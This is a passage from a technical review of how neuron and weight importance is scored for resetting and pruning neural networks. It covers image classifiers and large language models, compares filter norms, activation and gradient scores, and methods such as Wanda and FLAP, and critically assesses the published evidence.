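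In plain ReLU networks, the two methods largely agree. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that if a ReLU neuron is silent on all the data, the gradient at its total, before ReLU, is also zero. The gradient with respect to its activation can still be nonzero. For unit C, it is 20 times the loss's sensitivity to the car score, even when C is silent. On an image classification task that added new classes over time, resetting neurons chosen by either score improved accuracy by similar amounts.

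In the complex networks, ReGraMa did better than ReDo. With BRO-net, it led to higher rewards on four walking and standing tasks, and the advantage held when the researchers made the network deeper. ReDo made the agent with twice the default size perform worse. It brought only small gains to an agent based on a diffusion model, and with activation functions other than ReLU, it sometimes left a standard agent worse off than no resetting. Most of these comparisons used only four training runs per method. With tanh activations, the share of inactive neurons kept growing even under ReGraMa.

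GraMa measures whether a neuron is still learning, not whether the network's performance depends on it. A neuron that already works well may have a small gradient because little is left to correct. The most direct evidence on importance is a pruning test on the dog-walking task, where deleting the neurons that GraMa marked as inactive reduced performance less than deleting those that the activation score marked.

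Rescaling a ReLU unit changes both its activation and its gradient, so it can change how either score ranks the unit. Both scores also average over inputs, so they give little information about how often a neuron fires. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) examines the whole distribution of firing rates. This reveals neurons that almost never fire, as well as ReLU neurons that a count of dormant neurons leaves out because they fire on nearly every input and so act almost like linear units.

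*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) proposes resetting a neuron only when it has been silent for longer than a chosen percentile of its past intervals between firings. A neuron that normally fires once in a thousand inputs can therefore stay silent for several hundred inputs without being reset, but one that used to fire on every second input would be treated as dead and reset after the same silence.

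## Filter norms and channel norms as pruning criteria for image networks

ReDo gives a neuron with a low score new weights so that it can learn again. Pruning deletes the neuron permanently, so it matters more whether the score was right. Researchers have tested such scores most thoroughly in image networks, where they can delete whole filters and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Pruning by filter norm

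*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) describes a pruning method that many later papers compare against.

1. Add up the absolute values of each filter's weights, which gives its L1 norm.
2. Rank the filters in each layer by this sum.
3. Delete the filters with the smallest sums, along with their channels and the weights in the next layer that act on those channels.
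4. Retrain the smaller network to recover lost accuracy.

Ranking filters by the size of their weights requires no data. The rationale is that filters with small weights tend to produce weaker activations than others in the same layer. Deleting half of a layer's filters halves the computation in that layer and also in the next one, which then has half as many input channels.

Li, Kadav and colleagues chose how many filters to delete from each layer by pruning one layer at a time and measuring the accuracy, because the ranking doesn't determine this number. They then deleted fewer filters, or none, from the layers that were sensitive to pruning. They retrained each pruned network for a quarter of the original number of epochs.

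| Network and dataset | Computation saved | Original error | Error after pruning and retraining | Error of the small network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 34.2% | 6.75% | 6.60% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 27.6% | 6.96% | 6.94% | 8.69% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 6.47% | 6.70% | 7.06% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 24.2% | 26.77% | 27.83% | not given |

The errors after retraining are slightly too low, because they come from the epoch that did best on the test or validation data. The last column suggests that the surviving weights were worth keeping, but it doesn't show whether keeping other filters would have worked just as well.

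Li, Kadav and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which filters to delete from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Deleting the filters with the smallest norms gave better accuracy than deleting random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they deleted 90 per cent of the filters. Deleting the filters with the largest norms reduced accuracy quickly.

They also tried five scores based on activations, using all 50,000 training images. Four of them took the mean, the standard deviation, the L1 norm or the L2 norm of a channel's grid on each image and averaged it over the images. The fifth was the variance of the channel's L2 norm from image to image. The filter norm did better than all of them except the standard deviation, which did as well or better until about 60 per cent of a layer's filters had been removed. Beyond that, the standard deviation fell behind quickly, especially in the first three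 layers.

The standard deviation may have done better than the other activation scores because Li, Kadav and colleagues measured the channels before batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean. A channel with a high, constant level scores highly on the mean and on both norms but has a standard deviation of zero. Batch normalisation then removes that level.

### Counting zeros and estimating the loss

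Two other scores are common in this literature. The average percentage of zeros, or APoZ, comes from Hu and others, and Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Recovering from Random Pruning*. For a channel k with Z positions and a set of N images, it is

$$\mathrm{APoZ}_k = \frac{1}{NZ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big[A^k_{ij}(x_n)=0\big],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the activation after ReLU is zero and 0 otherwise. The channels with the most zeros go first. The assumption is that a channel that is usually silent contributes little to the output.

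Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change which of its activations are zero, so it changes the norms but not APoZ. But APoZ also ignores outgoing weights, and it counts an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 100. In the toy network, unit A is never zero, and units B and C are each zero on half of the pictures. APoZ therefore ranks the constant unit as the most important and ranks the stripe detector, which hardly matters, the same as the wheel detector, which determines the score.

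The Taylor score estimates how much the loss would change without the filter. If $w_s$ are the filter's weights and $g_s$ the gradients of the loss with respect to them, setting every weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\sum_s g_s w_s$. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, use the square of this estimate:

$$I = \Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2$$

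Suppose a filter has weights 2 and −1 with gradients −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so deleting the filter should raise the loss by about 0.5. Its score is the square of that sum, 0.25. A filter with a sum of +0.5 has the same score, although deleting it should lower the loss.

This score is closely related to gradient times activation. For a ReLU unit without a bias, the two products are equal on any single input because of the chain-rule identity behind the balancing theorem. The score therefore has the same weakness as other measures based on a single gradient. It also evaluates each filter separately, although pruning may remove hundreds together.

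### Norms under batch normalisation

Pruning by norm depends on the assumption that filters with smaller norms are less important. Ye and colleagues trace this assumption to linear regression, where a small coefficient often marks an unimportant variable. This works only if all the variables are on the same scale. For example, the coefficient for a person's height is a thousand times larger when height is measured in metres than in millimetres, though the prediction is the same.

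Networks have a similar problem across layers. Suppose we train a network of linear layers with a penalty on the absolute weights of every second layer, hoping to drive some of them to zero. Dividing the penalised weights by 10 and multiplying the other layers' weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged and cuts the penalty to a tenth, without making any weight zero. A norm of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in different layers.

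Their other objection is that batch normalisation cancels the scale of the filter before it. Yet VGG-16 had batch normalisation after every convolutional layer when Li, Kadav and colleagues pruned it, and the filter norm still did better than chance. A likely explanation is the way training sets the norms. If the loss doesn't depend on a filter's length, its gradient g is at right angles to the weights w, so a training step of size η can only make the filter longer:

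$$\lVert w - \eta g\rVert_2^2 = \lVert w\rVert_2^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$$

Weight decay shortens every filter a little at each step. A filter whose gradients stay small, because the loss hardly depends on what it detects, will shrink towards zero. Its norm then says something about its history in training, even though the norm has no effect on the output. (The right angle also makes $\sum_s g_s w_s$ zero, so the Taylor score is useless for such a filter unless we calculate it with the network's stored averages or apply it to γ instead.)

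Ye and colleagues avoid filter norms by working with γ, the learned scale in batch normalisation. After each ordinary training step, they move every γ towards zero by a fixed amount and stop at zero:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(\gamma)\,\max(|\gamma| - \mu\lambda,\ 0)$$

Here μ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is larger in layers whose channels take up more memory. With μλ = 0.001, a γ of 0.5 becomes 0.499 and a γ of 0.0008 becomes zero. If the loss depends on the channel, the loss gradient pushes γ back up.

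Once γ is zero, the channel has the same value, ReLU(β), at every position of every image. As with unit A, we can delete it if we adjust the next layer to make up for the missing constant. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and a filter in the next layer has weights on this channel that add up to 0.6. The channel always adds 0.3 to that filter's total, so we add 0.3 to that filter's bias when we delete the channel. If the next layer has batch normalisation, we subtract 0.3 from its stored mean instead.

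The replacement is exact except where the next layer pads the edges of the image with zeros, because part of the filter then covers the padding instead of the constant. Ye and colleagues fine-tune the network afterwards to correct the resulting error.

Ye and colleagues' method deletes only channels that have stopped varying, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that small channels are unimportant. But the scale of γ still affects which channels stop varying. Before training, they multiply the γs by a constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant. This leaves the network's initial function unchanged, but they report that it changes how training proceeds.

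### Norms that are too close together

Ranking filters only within their own layer avoids comparisons between layers, but the norms in a layer may still be too similar to be useful. He, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* that pruning by norm requires the norms to be widely spread, so that a threshold can clearly separate the filters to delete from those to keep, and the smallest norms to be close to zero, so that the deleted filters contribute almost nothing.

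Trained networks don't always meet these conditions. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, most filter norms were between 0.8 and 1.0, and the smallest was around 0.8. In the first layer of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, many filters had norms of about 0.000001, so there is little risk in deleting them.

Li, Kadav and colleagues had already found evidence that the spread of filter norms within a layer matters. VGG-16 kept its accuracy when they pruned filters from layers whose norms differed widely, but it was more sensitive to pruning in layers with similar norms.

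Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*. If four filters have norms of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, the last is the obvious one to delete. If the norms are 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, the first is the smallest, but the difference is too small to be a good reason to delete it.

They show that large filters tend to produce norms like these. Across many networks, a layer's weights looked roughly like independent random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the weights and d their number in each filter, the L2 norms have a mean of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. Relative to the mean, the spread is

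$$\frac{\sigma/\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

A 3 × 3 filter with 512 input channels has 4,608 weights, which gives a spread of 1/96, or about 1 per cent. The four norms in the example have roughly the same spread. Under this model, their differences are due to chance, so ranking the filters by norm is the same as ranking them at random.

Filter norms vary more in real layers than the model predicts. The filters in the last layer of ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights each. Assuming a mean norm of 0.9, the model predicts that nearly all their norms will fall between about 0.87 and 0.93. The actual range was several times wider, so some of the variation comes from training.

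Huang and colleagues conclude that this problem affects L1 norms less than L2 norms. But they measure spread by dividing the variance by the mean, a ratio that becomes ten times larger if every weight is multiplied by 10. If we divide the standard deviation by the mean, as above, the spread for a filter of this size is 1.1 per cent for the L1 norm and 1.0 per cent for the L2 norm.

The same formulas imply that ranking all the filters in a network together by norm favors those with more weights. Filters in the first stage of ResNet-56 have 144 weights, and those in the last stage have 576. With equal σ, the larger filters have twice the L2 norm and four times the L1 norm, so pruning by this ranking would remove the first stage's filters before most others. Huang and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores for each layer or guaranteeing every layer a minimum number of filters.

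### Redundant filters and the geometric median

A norm also describes each filter on its own, so we can't use it to tell whether two filters compute the same thing. If a layer has two identical filters with large norms, we can delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's without changing the output.

He, Liu and colleagues therefore look for the filters that the rest of the layer could most easily replace. They treat each filter as a point in space, with one coordinate for each weight. The geometric median of a set of points is the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. Finding it exactly is slow, so they calculate the total distance from each filter to the others,

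$$g(F_j) = \sum_k \lVert F_j - F_k\rVert_2,$$

and delete the filters for which it is smallest.

Suppose a layer has five filters with two weights each: (4, 0), (5, 0), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). The filter (4, 0) has the smallest norm, but (5, 0) has the smallest total distance to the other four, at 4 compared with about 5.8 for each of the others. Because (5, 0) is halfway between (5, 1) and (5, −1), its channel before ReLU is the average of theirs, and the next layer can largely reconstruct it.

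The score measures how central a filter is, which is not quite the same as how redundant it is. Two identical filters far from all the others would both have large total distances, so the method would keep both.

A more serious problem is that using the geometric median rarely changes which filters are pruned. If a layer's weights are centred on zero, its geometric median is close to the origin, so a filter's distance from the median is close to its L2 norm. Huang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.9 between the two norms and the geometric-median scores in most of the layers they examined. In the third convolutional layer of a VGG-16, the same eight filters ranked lowest on all of these scores.

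He, Liu and colleagues nevertheless report an advantage over the filter norm. Their VGG network scored 93.58 per cent on CIFAR-10 before pruning, and these are its accuracies after pruning.

| Fine-tuning | Filter norm | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.45% | 80.38% |
| 40 epochs | 93.22% | 93.24% |
| 160 epochs | 93.28% | 94.00% |

The lead of almost three points before fine-tuning fell to 0.02 after 40 epochs. The gap of 0.7 after 160 epochs is hard to interpret, because a better choice of filters should help most at the start. The gap may be partly due to how the longer training was set up.

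### Random pruning and retraining

If 40 epochs can erase a three-point lead, they might also erase the advantage of using a good score over using none. Mittal and colleagues tested this with VGG-16, which had an accuracy of 69 per cent on ImageNet before pruning. Starting from the last layer, they deleted the same share of filters from each layer and fine-tuned the network for one epoch after each deletion. They then fine-tuned the pruned network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the training data. For one level of pruning, they repeated this last step with all the data.

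| Score | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 50% deleted, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter norm (L1) | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| APoZ | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Size of the gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Only the filter norm consistently beat random pruning. With half the filters removed, it led by 2.4 points after fine-tuning on a tenth of the data and by 0.6 points after fine-tuning on all of it. In ResNet-50, however, random pruning was slightly better than the filter norm at every pruning level. The gradient score was worse than random pruning throughout. Unlike the Taylor score, it measures the size of the gradient without multiplying by the weights, so rescaling affects it too.

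The scores didn't help much on a narrower task, either. Mittal and colleagues pruned VGG-16 for only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tried a gradient score calculated from pictures of those classes. With 75 per cent of the filters deleted, the network reached 65.5 per cent accuracy using this score, 69.2 using random choice and 72.9 using the filter norm.

Retraining is only part of the explanation. Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, and random pruning did no more damage than pruning by score, except in the first four layers, where pruning by filter norm did less. This seems to conflict with Li, Kadav and colleagues, who found that pruning by filter norm worked better than random pruning in most layers of VGG-16.

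The dataset may explain the difference. VGG-16 is far larger than it needs to be for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the layers with 512 filters, Li, Kadav and colleagues could delete at least 60 per cent without affecting accuracy, even without retraining. A network like that probably has many filters that shrank during training and can be identified by their small norms. More of the filters are likely to be in use when the network has to distinguish the thousand classes of ImageNet.

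Li, Adamczewski and colleagues compared scores using another method that they also call random pruning. They chose at random how many filters each layer would lose, but used a score to choose which ones. For each score, they sampled 100 such networks that needed roughly the same amount of computation, adjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original channels as closely as possible, and kept the best networks for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the final network for 25 epochs.

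One of their scores comes close to measuring importance directly. It switches off a single channel and compares the network's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

$$I_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Another criterion, empirical sensitivity, measures a channel's relative effect on the totals in the next layer. The table shows errors on ImageNet. The percentages in its headings are the target share of computation left after pruning.

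| Score | VGG-16, 70% | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-50, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 26.63% | 30.24% | 23.85% |
| Filter norm (L1) | 27.14% | 34.98% | 24.77% |
| Filter norm (L2) | 27.01% | 35.18% | 24.33% |
| Geometric median | 27.96% | 34.50% | 24.65% |
| Taylor score | 27.04% | 34.66% | 24.69% |
| Switching off one channel | 27.22% | 35.10% | 24.66% |
| Empirical sensitivity | 26.76% | 35.34% | 24.66% |

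No score is consistently best. The geometric median is the worst on VGG-16 and the best on ResNet-18, while empirical sensitivity is the best on VGG-16 and the worst on ResNet-18. On ResNet-50, the best and worst scores are 0.44 points apart, while increasing fine-tuning from 25 to 100 epochs reduced that network's error by 0.75 points. The comparison can't detect small differences between scores, because each score was evaluated on its own random sample of networks, and these also differed in their number of parameters.

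### Why retraining can hide a bad score

Accuracy after retraining doesn't measure a unit's importance, only how well the remaining units can learn to do without it.

If we delete C from the toy network, no remaining unit responds to wheels, and the car score becomes nearly useless. But retraining all the weights can then turn B from a stripe detector into a wheel detector with a large outgoing weight. The network then does about as well as if we had deleted B and kept C. Someone who saw only the accuracies after retraining would wrongly conclude that B and C were equally important.

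Long retraining can make even the inherited weights irrelevant. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues also searched for a smaller ResNet-18 without starting from a trained network, then trained the result from scratch for 90 epochs. Its error was 31.68 per cent, while networks with inherited weights and the same computation target had errors between 31.66 and 32.08 per cent. If doing without inherited weights makes so little difference, choosing slightly better ones to keep can't help much. The number of channels in each layer may matter more than which channels are kept.

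Similar final accuracies don't show that all filters are equally important. Huang and colleagues go further and infer that filters with similar scores can differ in importance. They deleted random filters from layers where the scores were nearly equal, fine-tuned the network, and repeated this 20 times. With a fifth of its filters gone, a VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, ranged from 71.1 to 73.0 per cent. They may be right, but fine-tuning the same pruned network 20 times would also produce some range.

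### Weight size and measured importance

A more direct approach is to measure importance without retraining and compare it with weight size. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* does this for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the neurons to the network one by one in random order and recording how much each addition changes the accuracy v. A neuron's Shapley value is its average over all orders:

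$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where S is the set of neurons already present when neuron i joins. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, but each has a positive Shapley value because one of them always arrives first.

The researchers compared this value with the average absolute size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty on the weights, the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, which was just enough for the task, and rose with network size beyond that. With an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, the correlation was high at every network size.

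They suggest that every neuron contributes in a network of minimal size, so weight size does little to separate important neurons from unimportant ones. A larger network can rely on only some of its neurons, and a penalty shrinks the weights of the rest. Their ablations fit this account. In networks of 200 neurons trained with a penalty, deleting the 160 least important neurons did no harm, while deleting the 40 most important reduced accuracy to chance. Without a penalty, deleting the top 40 left accuracy at 50 per cent.

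The networks are tiny, and the explanation is only one of several that the researchers consider. But it agrees with the results for larger image networks, where filter norms worked best when many filters were close to zero, which is also when pruning is easiest.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compares two rankings of all the individual weights in a network, one by absolute value and the other by how much accuracy changes when a weight alone is set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only slightly more than 25 per cent of their weights, though unrelated rankings would share about 10 per cent. The second ranking is also unreliable in large networks, as the researchers acknowledge, because removing one weight out of millions changes accuracy by hardly more than noise.

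The result is clearer for groups of weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the same small constant to every weight in the largest tenth reduced accuracy by 45 points. Accuracy fell by 15 points for the next tenth and about 1 point for the smallest, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. The pattern isn't universal, since on another dataset, subtracting a constant from the weights reduced accuracy more for some of the lower groups than for the top one.

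The researchers then set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The network recovered from losing any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. When they divided that tenth further in two ResNets, removing a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent caused the lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other large weights.

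Such a narrow band might have a technical cause. The paper ranks filter weights and excludes biases, but it doesn't make clear how it treats the batch-normalisation scales, which are usually much larger than filter weights. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales, about 0.04 per cent of its parameters. If the ranking included them, setting the top 0.1 per cent to zero would switch off many whole channels, and retraining couldn't restore those channels while the scales stayed at zero.

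## Activation norms as pruning criteria for language models

Retraining an image classifier after pruning can make up for a poor choice of filters. Retraining a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute. Many methods therefore prune it once and leave the remaining weights as they are, so any mistake in the ranking stays in the model.

Most of these methods set individual weights to zero, so at 50 per cent sparsity half the weights are zero. The ranking that determines which weights to remove usually depends on the channels that enter a layer. In a language model, a channel is one entry of a layer's input vector, and it has one activation for each token.

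### Outlier features and the failure of weight size

The simplest method removes the smallest weights, much as filter-norm pruning removes the smallest filters. But a weight affects the output only through its product with an activation. Output i of a layer is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j,$$

so a weight of 0.01 on a channel at 100 adds as much as a weight of 1 on a channel at 1.

Dettmers and others found that some channels in large language models have activations 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, as Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) report in *PALS*. These outlier features occur in particular entries and layers, and setting them to zero sharply reduces accuracy. (Massive activations are larger still, but occur at only a few tokens.) Weights that multiply an outlier feature can be small and still matter a great deal.

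Jamshidi and Shvets removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 5.33 to 43.05 when they removed the smallest weights, but only to 12.92 when they also used the size of the activations to choose which weights to remove.

### The Wanda score

The second figure comes from Wanda, a method that multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input channel. To see why, run the model on some sample text and let $X_j$ be the list of channel j's activations, one per token. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes output i by $-W_{ij}x_j$ at each token. The L2 norm of that change over all the tokens is

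$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{j,t})^2} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

For a single weight, this is exact. A weight of 0.1 on a channel of norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on a channel of norm 2 scores 2. Wanda therefore keeps the smaller weight. (Jamshidi and Shvets use the channel's mean absolute activation instead of its L2 norm, which gives less weight to a few very large values.)

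The score partly passes the rescaling test. If we multiply a channel by 100 and divide the weights that read it by 100, every score stays the same. But if we multiply a unit's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, as we can with the linear half of a gated neuron, the scores of the incoming weights grow a hundredfold. This doesn't affect pruning if we compare each weight only with others that feed the same unit, but it can change which weights are pruned if we rank a whole layer together, as Jamshidi and Shvets do.

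### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation covers the removal of one weight, while pruning removes billions. Suppose two channels always have the same activations, with a norm of 5, and a unit reads them with weights of 1 and −1. Each weight scores 5, although removing both changes nothing. If both weights are 0.5, each scores only 2.5, but removing both changes the output by 5. In general, removing weights j and k from the same unit causes a squared change of

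$$S_{ij}^2 + S_{ik}^2 + 2\,W_{ij}W_{ik}\,(X_j\cdot X_k),$$

and Wanda has no equivalent of the last term. A unit with 4,096 inputs loses about 2,048 of them at 50 per cent sparsity, so there are about two million such pairs.

SparseGPT, an older and slower method, estimates these interactions and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. In Jamshidi and Shvets' comparison, it reached a perplexity of 13.45, no better than Wanda's 12.92. These figures come from a single run, but they also report that the two methods perform similarly on most benchmarks. Ignoring the interactions seems to do little harm at this level of sparsity.

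The derivation also considers only a weight's effect on its own layer's output. In the toy network, the weight that makes unit B respond to stripes would have a high score because removing it would lower B from 8 to 0, even though B changes the car score by at most 0.4.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, show how the score relates to the loss of the whole model. For a change ΔW in the weights, the loss changes by about

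$$\nabla L\cdot \Delta W + \tfrac12\,\Delta W^{\top} H\,\Delta W,$$

where H contains the second derivatives. They drop the first term because the gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero. They then drop every entry of H that links two different weights. Finally, they replace each remaining entry with the mean squared activation of the weight's input channel. The result is proportional to the square of Wanda's score, so it gives the same ranking. The last step is the one that loses the rest of the network, because it treats a given change in any output of the layer as equally harmful.

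### Constant channels and FLAP

Wanda measures activations from zero, so a constant channel can score highly. Suppose a channel is 10 at each of 100 tokens, which gives it a norm of 100. A weight of 0.3 on that channel scores 0.3 × 100 = 30, although a bias of 3 could replace the weight exactly.

FLAP is a pruning method that uses this fact. As Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, describe it, FLAP removes whole channels and adds their average contribution to the layer's bias. If $W_{:,j}$ is the list of weights that read channel j, the correction is $W_{:,j}\,\bar{x}_j$. The error that remains at each token is $W_{:,j}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, and its mean squared length is

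$$\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2^2.$$

This is FLAP's score, which measures how much the channel fluctuates. In effect, FLAP uses mean ablation instead of zero ablation, so it would remove the constant unit A first in the toy network.

A bias restores only the average, so every input gets the same correction. Kara laouar and colleagues report that FLAP's quality falls substantially when it removes a large share of the model. They instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights W, trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and replaces W with W + BA. This correction can vary with the input, but it requires some training.

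### Removing whole channels

Removing whole channels makes the weight matrices smaller, so the model runs faster on ordinary hardware. Scattered zeros in those matrices save time only with special hardware or software.

Without a bias correction, removing channel j changes the layer's output by $W_{ij}x_{j,t}$ for every output i and token t. The norm of all these changes is

$$\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert_2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

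The activation norm is therefore only half of the score. Some methods use it alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, cite one called RECAP, which prunes channels by their average activation. This ranking depends on each channel's arbitrary scale, as the ranking of unit C did.

Wang and colleagues study a different kind of pruning, which removes whole layers. This creates a mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, because the later layer receives a residual stream that lacks what the removed layers would have added. Removing layers 23 to 29 of LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 18.45.

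Their repair changes about 20 of the model's 4,096 channels, replacing each chosen channel's value x with ax + b, where a and b are fitted on sample text. Choosing the channels with the highest activations reduced perplexity to 15.23, and choosing those with the highest "variance" reduced it to 14.50.

Variance here has a different meaning from FLAP's. It compares a channel's value before the removed layers with its value after them, at the same token. For two values p and q, the variance is

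$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{4},$$

so it measures how much the missing layers would have changed the channel. A channel at 2,600 on both sides of the gap needs no correction, however large it is, while one that should have risen from 5 to 50 does.

The comparison covers one model and one set of removed layers, and the difference of 0.73 is small compared with the total damage. The result is plausible, but it is about which channels to repair, and a channel that needs no repair may still be essential.

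Wang and colleagues also changed single channels in a version of LLaMA2-7B with other layers removed, which had a perplexity of 9.14. Setting any one of five high-variance channels to zero raised perplexity to between 9.19 and 9.38, while multiplying one of them by ten raised it to between 17 and 94. The same changes to five ordinary channels had almost no effect. Multiplying a channel by ten changes its value nine times as much as setting it to zero. It also increases the divisor in the next normalisation layer, which shrinks every other channel.

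### Gradients and activations

Wanda leaves out the effect of later layers, which gradients could account for. Published experiments on whether gradients help measured different things, which may be why their results seem to disagree.

Gradient scores and activation scores also have more in common than their names suggest. At a single token, the chain rule gives

$$W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = W_{ij}\,x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

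Wanda measures $W_{ij}x_j$, the change in output $i$. A score based on weight times gradient multiplies this change by the loss's sensitivity to that output.

**Choosing what to remove during fine-tuning.** In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and feed-forward neurons from LLaMA-7B while fine-tuning it. The results below are for the model with half its parameters removed, and accuracy is the mean over seven reasoning benchmarks.

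| Score | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 12.63 | 66.09% |
| Weight size | 32.59 | 52.79% |
| Weight × gradient | 30.45 | 56.28% |
| Weight × gradient estimated from LoRA | 28.46 | 56.57% |

Both gradient scores beat weight size. The estimate from LoRA's small matrices needed less than half the memory of the full gradient, 5.5 gigabytes against 11.6. But Liu and colleagues didn't test a score based on activation norms, so their results don't show whether gradient scores are better than Wanda or FLAP.

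Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Train Large, Deploy Compact*, do compare gradients with activations, and argue that gradient-based pruning is more robust. Part of their case is a proof about a single attention module with queries Q, keys K and values V. For activation-based pruning, they assume that each of these three changes by at most ε. The module's output Z then changes by at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lVert Q\rVert + \lVert K\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert \hat{V}\rVert\right)\varepsilon,$$

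where d is the length of each query and $\hat{V}$ contains the values after pruning. This limit grows with the size of the activations. For gradient-based pruning, they assume that pruning each of the three weight matrices changes the *loss* by at most ε, and conclude that the total change is at most 3ε.

The second assumption already includes most of the conclusion. Randomly chosen weights would also satisfy it if the loss changed by no more than ε. A gradient score only estimates the change in loss, and the estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for min(y, 1).

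Their experiment with a small attention model has a similar problem. Pruning by gradients raised the loss from 0.00065 to 0.00083, and pruning by activations raised it to 0.00223. Both methods used the same numerical limit, but gradient pruning applied it to the loss and activation pruning applied it to a layer's output.

Yu and colleagues' tests on a real model are better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with large LoRA matrices, then pruned these to a smaller rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A). The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and programming tasks, averaged over three runs.

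| Method | Maths, rank 64 to 8 | Code, rank 64 to 8 | Maths, rank 128 to 64 | Code, rank 128 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT (activations) | 67.28% | 41.43% | 69.71% | 43.82% |
| LLM-Pruner (gradients) | 69.88% | 42.25% | 70.88% | 44.38% |
| Yu and colleagues' method (gradients) | 69.02% | 42.32% | 71.16% | 44.32% |

Both gradient methods did better in every column, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The setting favours them, though, because a model in the middle of fine-tuning still has sizeable gradients. Gradients are much smaller in a finished model, which is why Tian and colleagues could drop the first term of the expansion.

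Jamshidi and Shvets pruned a finished model, always using Wanda's score to choose which weights to remove within a layer. They used the other scores, including those based on gradients, only to decide what share of its weights each layer would lose, between 45 and 55 per cent.

| How the layers' shares were set | Perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 47.32 |
| Weight × gradient | 38.61 |
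| At random | 24.37 |
| Equal shares | 12.92 |
| 99th percentile of activations | 10.96 |

They suggest two explanations for the poor results with gradients. A layer may have small gradients because it has finished learning, even though the model depends on it. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while pruning removes half of them.

Both are reasonable, but the experiment itself is shaky. The two gradient results and the random one come from single runs. The printed formula for a layer's share is

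$$\text{target} + \alpha \times \text{score},$$

with positive α, so it removes *more* from layers with high scores, whereas the text says that such layers lose less. If the experiment followed the formula, the layers with the largest gradients lost the most weights, and a result worse than random would count in favour of gradients.

The accuracy figures are also oddly regular. Each pruning method keeps almost exactly the same share of the original accuracy across four benchmarks: about 80.5 per cent for weight size, 91.8 for Wanda and 93.3 for the percentile method. Separate benchmarks rarely agree this closely, so these results need an independent check.

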